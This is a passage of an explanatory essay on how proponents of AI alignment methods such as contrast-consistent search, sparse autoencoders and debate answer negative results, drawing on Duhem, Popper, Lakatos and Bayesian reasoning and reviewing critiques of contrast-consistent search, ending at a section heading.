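# How proponents of AI alignment methods answer damaging negative results

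## What a negative result tests, and five ways to answer one

AI alignment is research that aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, and to find out whether they do. Researchers propose methods, make claims about what each can achieve, and test those claims by experiment. A negative result is a finding that a method fails to do what researchers expected, or does no better than a simpler alternative. The method's proponents, the people who invented or developed it, sometimes then give it up. When they defend it, they tend to reply in one of five ways: they narrow the claim, dispute the metric, object that the test is too simple or unlike real use, promise that scale or a better variant will fix the problem, or give the method a new use.

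Three alignment methods have met with negative results and drawn replies of this kind.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a language model's internal activations to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a step towards identifying a model's knowledge, as distinct from the text it produces, without labelled answers.

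A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's internal numbers into a few parts from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept a person can recognise. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) hoped that SAEs would help researchers detect and fix hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact), debug unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents.

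Debate is a scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed human judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The proposal's central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Research on debate continues, for instance in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

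### Activations, probes, baselines and test data

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations contain what the model has computed about the text so far, but they aren't labeled to show which number or combination of numbers represents what.

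A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To fit an ordinary probe for harmful requests, for example, a researcher labels a set of requests as harmful or harmless, then adjusts the weights until p is high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a way to study what the layers of a network do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

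A baseline is the simpler method, or the absence of any method, that researchers compare a result against. A new technique that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly looks strong beside coin-flipping, which gets 50%, but much weaker if simply asking the model gets 79%. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a result counts as negative. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising gains from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

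Test data are out of distribution when they differ in kind from the data used to fit the method. Suppose a researcher uses film reviews to fit a probe that detects whether an opinion is positive or negative. Film reviews held back from the fitting are new to the probe but in distribution. Reviews of vacuum cleaners are out of distribution, and a probe that relies on words such as "plot" and "cast" will do badly on them. Safety researchers care about this harder kind of test because people will use a deployed system in ways its developers did not collect examples of.

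### Why a failed prediction does not identify the fault

The classic account of what a scientist learns from a failed prediction comes from the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. He had published the basic idea in 1894, some twelve years before the book (Brenner 1990, *Holism a century ago*). Duhem argued that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about how the instruments work, what they measure, and what else is going on in the apparatus. If the predicted event does not occur, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take the watch apart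 and examine each wheel.

One of his examples comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in a ray of polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener derived from this that a particular arrangement of beams should produce bands of light and dark. He found no bands in that arrangement and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the experiment if average potential energy measures brightness instead.

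The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote the bundle out in symbols. Slightly simplified, it reads:

(T and A₁ and A₂ and Cₚ and Cₙ) → O

T is the theory under test, A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary theories (one of them perhaps about the measuring instrument), Cₚ is the clause "other things being equal", Cₙ is the claim that the experimenters set up the conditions they reported, and O is the predicted observation. When O fails, we can conclude only that at least one of T, A₁, A₂, Cₚ and Cₙ is false. Meehl added that the derivation of the prediction, represented by the arrow, can also be weak. Researchers often derive predictions through steps that seem obvious and that nobody writes down, and when the derivation is loose, a failed prediction cannot strictly refute the theory.

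How much a failure should count against a claim depends on how much one trusts the auxiliary assumptions tested with it. Suppose a researcher gives the claim a 70% chance of being true before the test and gives each of three independent auxiliary assumptions 90%. Suppose also that the prediction is certain to succeed if all four are true, and that its chance of failing is the same in every other case. After a failure, the claim's probability drops from 70% to about 39%, which weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. If each auxiliary had started at 99%, the claim's probability would drop to about 6%. A critic who treats a failed experiment as fatal is in effect giving each auxiliary something like 99%, while a proponent who dismisses the failure is giving each something like 90% or lower.

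Duhem confined his argument to physics, but later philosophers have mostly extended it to every field of inquiry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. It applies easily to debate. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, one might predict that people who judge debates will choose the right answer more often than people who judge without them. That prediction also depends on competent debaters, judges who follow the argument, questions on which argument can help, and a correct answer key.

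This does not justify every defence that proponents might offer. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem did not hold that one can always rescue a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Blaming an auxiliary assumption can also be wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same thing and proposed a planet named Vulcan, which does not exist. The two replies had the same logical form, so judging whether a reply is fair requires criteria beyond logic.

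### The five replies

An invented example shows what a proponent denies with each reply. A company sells a smoke detector and claims it warns a household of fire in time to escape. A tester mounts the detector on a kitchen ceiling, lights a smoke pellet on the worktop, and counts a success if the alarm sounds within sixty seconds. The detector succeeds in four trials out of ten. A cheap older detector, used as the baseline, succeeds in nine.

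**Narrowing.** The company answers that it makes the device for bedrooms and hallways and never promised anything about kitchens. A proponent who narrows denies that the claim implied the prediction. In Meehl's scheme, the fault then lies in the arrow from claim to prediction. The result doesn't count against the claim, but the claim covers less than many buyers had supposed. Buyers can check this answer against what the company printed on the box before the test. Alignment claims are often harder to interpret. Irving and colleagues stated their central claim about lying in general terms, but added that its truth in any particular setting is an empirical matter, and much of their reasoning concerns debaters who play optimally. Careful readers could disagree about whether that implies a prediction about two ordinary people arguing in front of a third.

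**Disputing the metric.** The company might instead say that sixty seconds is an arbitrary limit, and that the alarm sounded within ninety seconds every time, early enough for anyone to get out. Here the proponent accepts the prediction and the readings but denies that the score measures success. Poincaré defended Neumann in the same way. Proponents of sparse autoencoders can easily make this reply, since Lieberum and colleagues, who had trained hundreds of these autoencoders, acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a reliable metric of their quality.

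**Calling the test a toy, or out of distribution.** The proponent denies that the test resembles the intended use, either because the tester simplified the task too far or because the data differ in kind from those the method was built for. The company could say that a smoke pellet is unlike a burning sofa, because its engineers tuned the sensor on smoke from wood and fabric, and pellet smoke has different particles. Alignment researchers can hardly avoid this objection, because to score a method they need questions whose answers they already know, while CCS and debate are for questions that people cannot reliably check. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten standard datasets with known labels. Irving and colleagues ran their one experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier in place of the human judge. Both sets of results were favourable, but the objection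 applies to them as much as it would to failures.

**Promising scale or a better variant.** The company says next year's detector will have a second sensor and will pass. It accepts that the tested device failed at a fair task, and denies only that this version represents the method. In AI, the promised improvement is often scale, meaning a larger model, more data or more computing power. But nobody has yet tested the improved version on which this defence depends. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a flaw is one that engineering will fix or one inherent in the approach. Even specialists such as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing about sparse autoencoders, called that distinction "extremely hard" to draw.

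**Repurposing.** The company stops selling the device as a fire alarm and offers it as a damp alarm for bathrooms, because its engineers have noticed that the sensor responds reliably to steam. A proponent who repurposes a method concedes the failure and changes the goal. The new claim needs its own test against a suitable baseline, such as a cheap humidity gauge, because the kitchen trials provide no evidence for it.

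Proponents can combine these replies, but some are hard to reconcile. If a company says that its detector was never meant for kitchens and also that the next model will pass the kitchen test, it is unclear which claim the company is defending.

### When proponents are also the critics

In alignment research, the people who report a failure are often those who had most hoped for a success. This differs from the situation Duhem described in physics, where he assumed two rival camps. He thought that nothing delays a needed reform more than vanity, which leads physicists to go easy on their own theories and judge a rival's harshly.

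Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest example. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, named scaling them up as one of its two main goals. That August, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Producing it took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Seven of its eight authors had worked on Gemma Scope. The group behind *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* wrote that it "really wanted SAEs to win".

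When a proponent of a method reports a negative result, defenders cannot easily blame hostility or inexperience with the method. A proponent also knows the auxiliary assumptions better than an outsider does, and may publish the best excuses along with the failure. Smith and colleagues did this when they listed possible explanations for their result, including some in which the autoencoders had worked as intended. Work on the method continued after their report. Google released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as covering the whole Gemma 3 family of models, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

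## How to tell a fair reply from an evasion

Since the 1930s, philosophers of science have argued over when a scientist may fairly rescue a theory from a failed test. They wrote mostly about physics, chemistry and psychology, where a failed test threatens a theory about the world. In alignment, a failed test usually threatens a claim that a method works, but proponents can protect that claim in much the same ways.

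### Popper's rules against rescues

In 1919 a British expedition under Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to check Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends their light. The philosopher Karl Popper admired this prediction because it was risky. If the photographs had shown no shift in the stars' positions, Einstein's theory would have failed.

Popper contrasted this with the theories of the psychologist Alfred Adler. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls once describing to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour, and he counted this against it.

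A theory can also start out testable and become untestable. Popper's example was Marx's theory of history, which in its early form made predictions about the coming revolution. When these failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper accepted that a theory can always be rescued this way, but he thought the rescue destroys, or at least lowers, its scientific status.

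In the chapter "Falsifiability" of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper listed four ways to rescue a theory and proposed a rule against the abuse of each. The table applies them to the hypothetical smoke detector that failed a kitchen test with smoke pellets.

| Way to rescue a theory | Popper's rule | Applied to the smoke detector |
|---|---|---|
| Add an assumption for the occasion | Accept it only if the theory becomes easier to refute | The company may blame the pellets if it also predicts that they will fail to set off the alarm in bedrooms |
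| Change what a term means | Treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh | If "fire" now means a bedroom fire, the company needs bedroom trials |
| Doubt the experimenter | Accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with another one | The company has to run trials of its own |
| Doubt the theorist, and hope for a better derivation later | Disregard the hope | "Next year's detector will pass" earns no credit yet |

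The last row applies Popper's rule a little more broadly than he did. He was writing about logical derivations that someone might one day discover, but a promise that a larger model will succeed has the same weakness.

These rules are less strict than Popper's reputation suggests. He wanted scientists to drop a theory only when a reproducible effect contradicted it, not over a few stray observations. He also let them attribute a measurement to error if nobody could repeat it. But he insisted that scientists agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, and he doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done so.

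Some later writers think Popper worried too much about ad hoc assumptions, which scientists introduce just to save a theory. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* calls his belief in their dangers unfounded and defends one of them, the hypothesis that led to the discovery of Neptune, as rational at the time. Gershman (2019) also cites Neptune as evidence that ad hoc hypotheses can lead to discoveries. Popper's first rule seems to allow the Neptune hypothesis, though, because astronomers could have looked where it predicted a planet and found nothing.

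### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

Scientists can always save a theory by adjusting something else, so Imre Lakatos, a professor of logic in London, proposed to judge the adjustments. He set out his account of science in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Musgrave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his account as a radical revision of Popper's.

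Lakatos assessed a whole series of theories together, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, supporters change the auxiliary assumptions that form a protective belt around the core.

Lakatos judged changes to a theory by the series of theories they produce, where each theory modifies the last to deal with some failure and keeps the parts that have not been refuted. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new, unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. Lakatos called a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. He required a confirmed prediction only now and then, not at every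 step. This standard is hard on replies that narrow a claim, because it treats a revision that merely reinterprets the old theory to assert less as a verbal solution.

A research programme also contains a plan for improving its own models. Newton began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed sun. He knew this was wrong, since his own third law requires the sun to move as well. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, and finally included the forces between them. We learn little about the core when an early model fails, because the plan was already to replace that model. Lakatos was less forgiving of patches from outside the plan, and called them ad hoc even when they made new predictions that came true.

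When a researcher answers a failure by promising a better variant, it matters when she planned that variant. If she described a small experiment as a first step and named the next steps before seeing the result, her plan is roughly like Newton's. If she thought of the next step only after the failure, she may still be right, but the failure is stronger evidence against the method.

One of Lakatos's historical examples is William Prout, a physician who proposed in 1815 that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. But chemists measured chlorine's atomic weight at about 35.5.

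The measurement refutes Prout only if the chlorine was pure. Lakatos split that assumption in two. The first part is that any gas that has gone through certain purifying procedures is pure chlorine, and the second is that this particular gas went through them. A careful chemist checks the second and takes the first for granted. Prout's supporters attacked the first and tried to develop better methods of purification.

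In Lakatos's account, defenders of Prout's hypothesis improved chemical technique but could not get rid of the fractional atomic weights that contradicted it. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. Marignac accepted the accuracy of Stas's experiments but replied that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancies. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages over different kinds of atom, but his theories of how to separate them failed. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of different weight can behave identically in every chemical reaction, so chemical purification could never have separated them, though physical methods can. Ordinary chlorine, for example, is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

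So "your samples are impure" was correct, though in a sense nobody had in mind in 1815. Lakatos concluded that chemists never had a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but he admitted in his footnotes that he had tidied the history. Prout himself denied any anomalies and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36, and the decisive discovery came from a different research programme. For most of the century the reply looked much like an evasion, since its supporters kept blaming impurities they could not remove.

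### How long may a proponent wait?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected, in the same 1970 volume, that Lakatos's standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. But any limit would be arbitrary, because a programme that looks degenerating today may be at the start of a long advance, as Prout's was. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, he argued, the standard never requires anyone to abandon a programme, and Lakatos was keeping it as a "verbal ornament".

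Lakatos replied in a 1971 paper, later collected in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising scientists what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but she may not "deny its poor public record". Lakatos wanted the scores of rival programmes to be on public display at all times. He thought that journals should refuse papers that merely restate a degenerating position or explain away the evidence against it, and that funders should refuse to support such work.

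This meets the objection only in part. An editor or funder still has to decide at some point that a programme has degenerated far enough, which brings back the time limit. Lakatos conceded that such decisions need common sense and must be open to appeal. Requiring an honest record is easier to apply. A researcher can keep working on an alignment method after a string of failures, provided she reports them as failures and does not describe the method as more reliable than they suggest.

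Lakatos also conceded that with enough ingenuity and some luck, scientists can defend even a false theory progressively for a long time. A successful new prediction is good evidence that a reply was fair, but it does not prove that the method works.

### What a failed test should do to belief

A developer who must decide this year whether to rely on a method cannot wait as long as Prout's supporters did, but probability theory can give a provisional answer. In the Bayesian approach, a person states how strongly she believes each assumption before a test, then revises those beliefs by a fixed rule after seeing the result.

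Suppose a researcher gives a method a 0.6 chance of working and, independently, gives a test a 0.8 chance of being fair. An unfair test is one that even a working method would often fail. She then estimates how likely the method is to fail the test in each case.

| Situation | Belief before the test | Chance of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method works, test fair | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
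| Method works, test unfair | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.084 |
| Method does not work, test fair | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.288 |
| Method does not work, test unfair | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |

The products add up to 0.468, the overall chance of a failure. If the method fails the test, the researcher divides each product by that total. Her belief that the method works becomes (0.024 + 0.084) / 0.468, or about 0.23. Her belief that the test was fair becomes (0.024 + 0.288) / 0.468, or about 0.67. She should now doubt both the method and the test, but the method much more.

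Suppose instead that she had distrusted the test from the start, giving it only a 0.4 chance of being fair. The same failure would then lower her belief in the method from 0.6 to about 0.42. Objecting that the test was unfair therefore helps defend a method only to the extent that people doubted the test beforehand. Even if she had been certain that the test was unfair, her belief would still fall to about 0.54, because a method that does not work fails the unfair test more often than one that does.

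The philosopher Jon Dorling used this kind of calculation in 1979 to argue that scientists can rationally keep a theory after a refutation. His example was the moon, which appeared to speed up slightly over the centuries. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers considered it a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now counted against Newton's theory. Astronomers could keep the theory by giving up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

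Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, starts with a degree of belief of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption. After Adams's correction, belief in the theory falls only to about 0.897, while belief in the assumption falls to about 0.003.

Newton's theory survived mainly because its rivals could not explain the moon's motion either. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the belief astronomers gave to alternatives went to theories that would produce such an effect. He showed that it mattered less that astronomers trusted the theory more than the assumption. If they had started with a belief of 0.6 in the theory and 0.9 in the assumption, their belief in the theory would still have fallen only to 0.56, and their belief in the assumption to 0.07.

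This protection disappears when a rival theory easily predicts the awkward result. Dorling's example was Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most other theories would have predicted, so the result counted heavily against Marx's theory. Alignment tests are usually closer to this case than to the moon example, because the main rival to "this method works" is "this method does not work", which predicts a failure without further assumptions. The invented example therefore puts the chance of failure at 0.9 when the method does not work.

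Philosophers disagree about how much the Bayesian approach settles. Gershman lists Michael Strevens among those who have developed the approach since Dorling. Mayo (1996) reports in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Colin Howson and Peter Urbach claimed Bayes's theorem answers the questions Lakatos left open. Hartmann (2024) regards Bayesianism as a progressive programme in the study of scientific method, but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. He recalls that Mayo called it "Dorling's Homework Problem".

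Bayes' rule is hard to use in real disputes mainly because researchers have to find the starting probabilities themselves. A researcher can use the rule to revise her beliefs, but not to establish whether the test was fair. After a failure, a proponent may also decide that he never trusted the test. What he wrote about the test beforehand is better evidence of what he believed, and so is whether he had cited similar tests when their results were favourable.

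### Five questions for the cases

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a reply. The questions also apply to critics, since either side can change its standard for success after an unwelcome result.

1. **Is the narrower claim found in texts written before the failure?** If it is, the critic may have tested something that nobody promised. The prominence of the limit matters too, because a caveat late in a paper does not cancel a broad claim in its summary. If the limit appears only afterwards, the proponent has made a new and smaller claim.

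2. **Does the reply predict something new that could fail?** "A larger model will do better" hardly qualifies, since a proponent can always ask for a larger one still. A reply that names the model, the task and the score to beat does qualify.

3. **Did anyone test that prediction, and did it hold?** A confirmed prediction can make up for a "no" to the first question, as it did for the astronomers who proposed a new planet only after Uranus had strayed. If nobody has tested the prediction, the reply remains open, and the method's record meanwhile includes the failure.

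4. **Would the same objection also discount the method's successes?** If pellet smoke is too unlike real smoke, then any earlier trials that the detector passed with pellets count for less as well. This depends on what is wrong with the test. When a test is too hard, a success on it is still impressive. In the invented example, a pass on a test that is certainly unfair raises belief in the method from 0.6 to about 0.82.

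5. **Does what is left still serve the original safety purpose?** A method can survive every other question by doing something useful that has little to do with the reason people wanted it. The smoke detector may turn out to be an excellent damp alarm, but its buyers would still need something to warn them of a fire.

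## Contrast-consistent search: the first failed checks and the authors' narrower claim

Three sets of critical results on contrast-consistent search (CCS) appeared within seven months of its publication in December 2022. Collin Burns, one of its inventors, answered the earliest critic in detail. He and his coauthors had already written about the method's limits, so readers can check which parts of his answer were new.

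### How the method works

An ordinary probe for truth is trained on human labels, so it may pick up what people believe, including their mistakes. Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues used the fact that when a statement is true, its negation is false. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Write each yes-or-no question out twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" make up a contrast pair. One of the two texts is right, and the researcher does not need to know which.
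2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last token of each.
3. Average the activations of all the texts that end in "Yes" and subtract this average from each of them. Do the same, separately, for the texts that end in "No". The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and this step should remove the effect of the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe, p = σ(w·x + b), by adjusting w and b until a quantity called the loss is as low as possible.

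The loss for one pair is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p₋ its output for the "No" text. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one output is close to 0. The researcher averages the sum over all the pairs.

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
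|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.53 |

The confidence term prevents a probe from reaching a perfect loss by giving 0.5 to everything. With this term, the lowest loss a constant output can achieve is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, by giving 0.4 to everything. A probe with a loss above 0.20 does worse, by this measure, than one that gives 0.4 whatever the input.

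To answer a question, the researcher averages p₊ and 1 − p₋ and reads anything above 0.5 as "Yes". But the first two rows of the table have the same loss and give opposite answers, so a low loss doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, so no CCS probe can score below 50%.

### What Burns and colleagues claimed

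Burns and colleagues tried CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They compared it with the model's direct answers, adjusted so that each option came up half the time. They also tried two simpler ways of sorting contrast pairs. One uses the top principal component, the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. The other searches for a direction along which those differences fall into two tight groups. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a probe fitted to labelled answers as a ceiling.

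| Model | Asking directly | CCS | Top principal component | Two-group search | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 83.7 |

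CCS beat asking the models directly by 4 points on average, and the paper's abstract leads with that gain. Much of it comes from one model, T5, without which the average gain would be just under 2 points.

A second result was more directly relevant to safety. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of the questions, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find the right answer when a model's output was wrong. But they reported in a footnote that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model simply because it was unfamiliar.

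They attributed these successes to the logical consistency of truth, which they expected few other features of a language model to share. A probe fitted to one dataset also worked on others, even when the answer labels were different. Their heading for this result states without qualification that CCS finds a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, but in the text they conclude only that CCS "may approximately find" one.

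In a companion post for alignment researchers, Burns imagined a future language model that knows things no human does. Its activations might contain several features that obey the logic of truth, perhaps one for what is true and another for what a person would say is true. He conjectured that there would be only a few such truth-like features, so researchers would need only about one to three bits of extra information to pick the right one from two to eight candidates. He thought that even needing ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

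He also said the paper gave no evidence that current models have beliefs in a deep sense, that CCS could separate a model's beliefs from what a person would say, or that it could catch a model lying. He called the method a prototype and wrote that it sometimes did no better than chance.

### Random probes, twenty probes and the test loss

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on two of the models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. CCS had worked best on UnifiedQA. Roger thought GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token, was closest to the models he cared about. He kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so the models did contain the information CCS was meant to find.

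In one check, a single CCS probe fitted to all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, which is evidence that CCS detects something the datasets share. The results of other checks were less favourable.

Roger first tested random, unfitted probes, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of this is due to the scoring rule, which counts a probe that gets 25% of the answers right as getting 75% right. But random probes would still score near 50% if right and wrong answers were thoroughly mixed in the activations. On these datasets, right and wrong answers are apparently so far apart that many arbitrary directions separate them. CCS scored higher than the random probes, but it should have been compared with their 75% average, a baseline the CCS paper had never measured.

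Roger then looked for further probes, using an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. He fitted one CCS probe, then a second with weights orthogonal to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on up to twenty. Average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Combinations of good probes are often good probes too, so he estimated that picking out the right one would take at least twenty bits of information.

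Finally, Roger measured the loss on test questions, which Burns and colleagues had not reported. It was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of the constant answer, yet accuracy stayed high. The last row of the loss table shows how this can happen. A probe that gives 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No" assigns a high probability to two contradictory statements. But the average of 0.95 and 0.10 (1 minus 0.90) is 0.525, so the probe answers "Yes", and the pair counts as a success if that is right. Roger also learned from Burns that the paper's opening illustration, which shows the probe cleanly separating right from wrong answers, used training data, though the caption did not mention it.

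Small changes of format also mattered on GPT-J. When Roger added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer, although a probe trained on labels did as well as before. CCS was more robust when applied eight layers earlier.

### Which part of the method does the work?

The AI researcher Scott Emmons based his criticism on the average accuracies that Burns and colleagues had already published: 71.2% for CCS, and 69.8% and 69.2% for the two simpler methods. Those methods use contrast pairs but not the CCS loss, and they reach 98% and 97% of CCS's accuracy. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance and that the new loss adds little.

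His percentages make the simpler methods look somewhat closer to CCS than they are, because the scoring rule guarantees every method at least 50%. Asking the model directly scores 67.2%. CCS gains 4.0 points over that, and the simpler methods gain 2.0 and 2.6. An appendix to the paper reports slightly higher averages for the simpler methods, 70.1% and 70.2%, which would put their gains at about three quarters of CCS's. Emmons suspected that even the remaining gap might come from a detail, since CCS can shift its threshold between the two answers while the simpler methods fix it at zero.

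Emmons also showed, again crediting Belrose, that the simpler methods do not do entirely without consistency. Suppose a direction gives the two texts in a pair the scores s₊ and s₋. After normalisation both scores average zero, so the quantity that the top principal component maximises is

Var(s₊ − s₋) = E[s₊²] + E[s₋²] − 2E[s₊s₋]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A standard technique from statistics therefore already favours confident and consistent directions, as long as someone has first built the contrast pairs.

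This result is negative in that CCS hardly beats a simpler alternative, but Burns and colleagues had published the figures and described all three methods as competitive. The result weakened their explanation, because if the loss contributes little, the accuracy of CCS is weak evidence that searching for logical consistency leads to the truth.

### A low loss without the truth

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the explanation more directly. They used LLaMA 30b, a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta, and built contrast pairs from plain factual sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 depending on the layer, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, effectively chance.

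At two of the three layers, they could trace the failure to the probes detecting the word "not". The probes gave an average of 0.97 or more to sentences without a negation and less than 0.04 to sentences with one, whether or not the sentences were true. A probe that does this gets a near-perfect loss because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation.

The normalisation step should prevent this. For a linear probe, it at least ensures that the weighted sums have the same average in both halves of the data. But the probes that produced these figures were small neural networks, which can exploit subtler differences. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, reports that linear probes did no better, with losses from 0.002 to 0.004 and accuracies from 53% to 56%.

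They also gave a reason to expect such failures however well the normalisation works. Take any property P that a sentence x might have, such as being commonly believed. The probability that x is true and commonly believed, and the probability that x is false or not commonly believed, always add up to 1:

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can thus be as consistent as a probe for truth. Researchers at Google DeepMind later proved more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

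The experiment has a weakness that the logical argument does not share. Burns and colleagues had stated in their paper that CCS can work only where a probe fitted with labels would also work, and it is unclear whether LLaMA's activations met that condition. Levinstein and Herrmann fitted labelled probes too, and those also had trouble with negation. Labelled probes that scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts scored 37% to 41% on negated facts, and 53% to 60% after the researchers added the unnegated facts and negated sentences about companies to the training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the result on negation and suggests that it depends more on the model than on the probe. If so, CCS's chance-level accuracy is partly due to LLaMA, though it still shows that a probe can reach a very low loss without tracking truth.

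### Burns's reply and the earlier record

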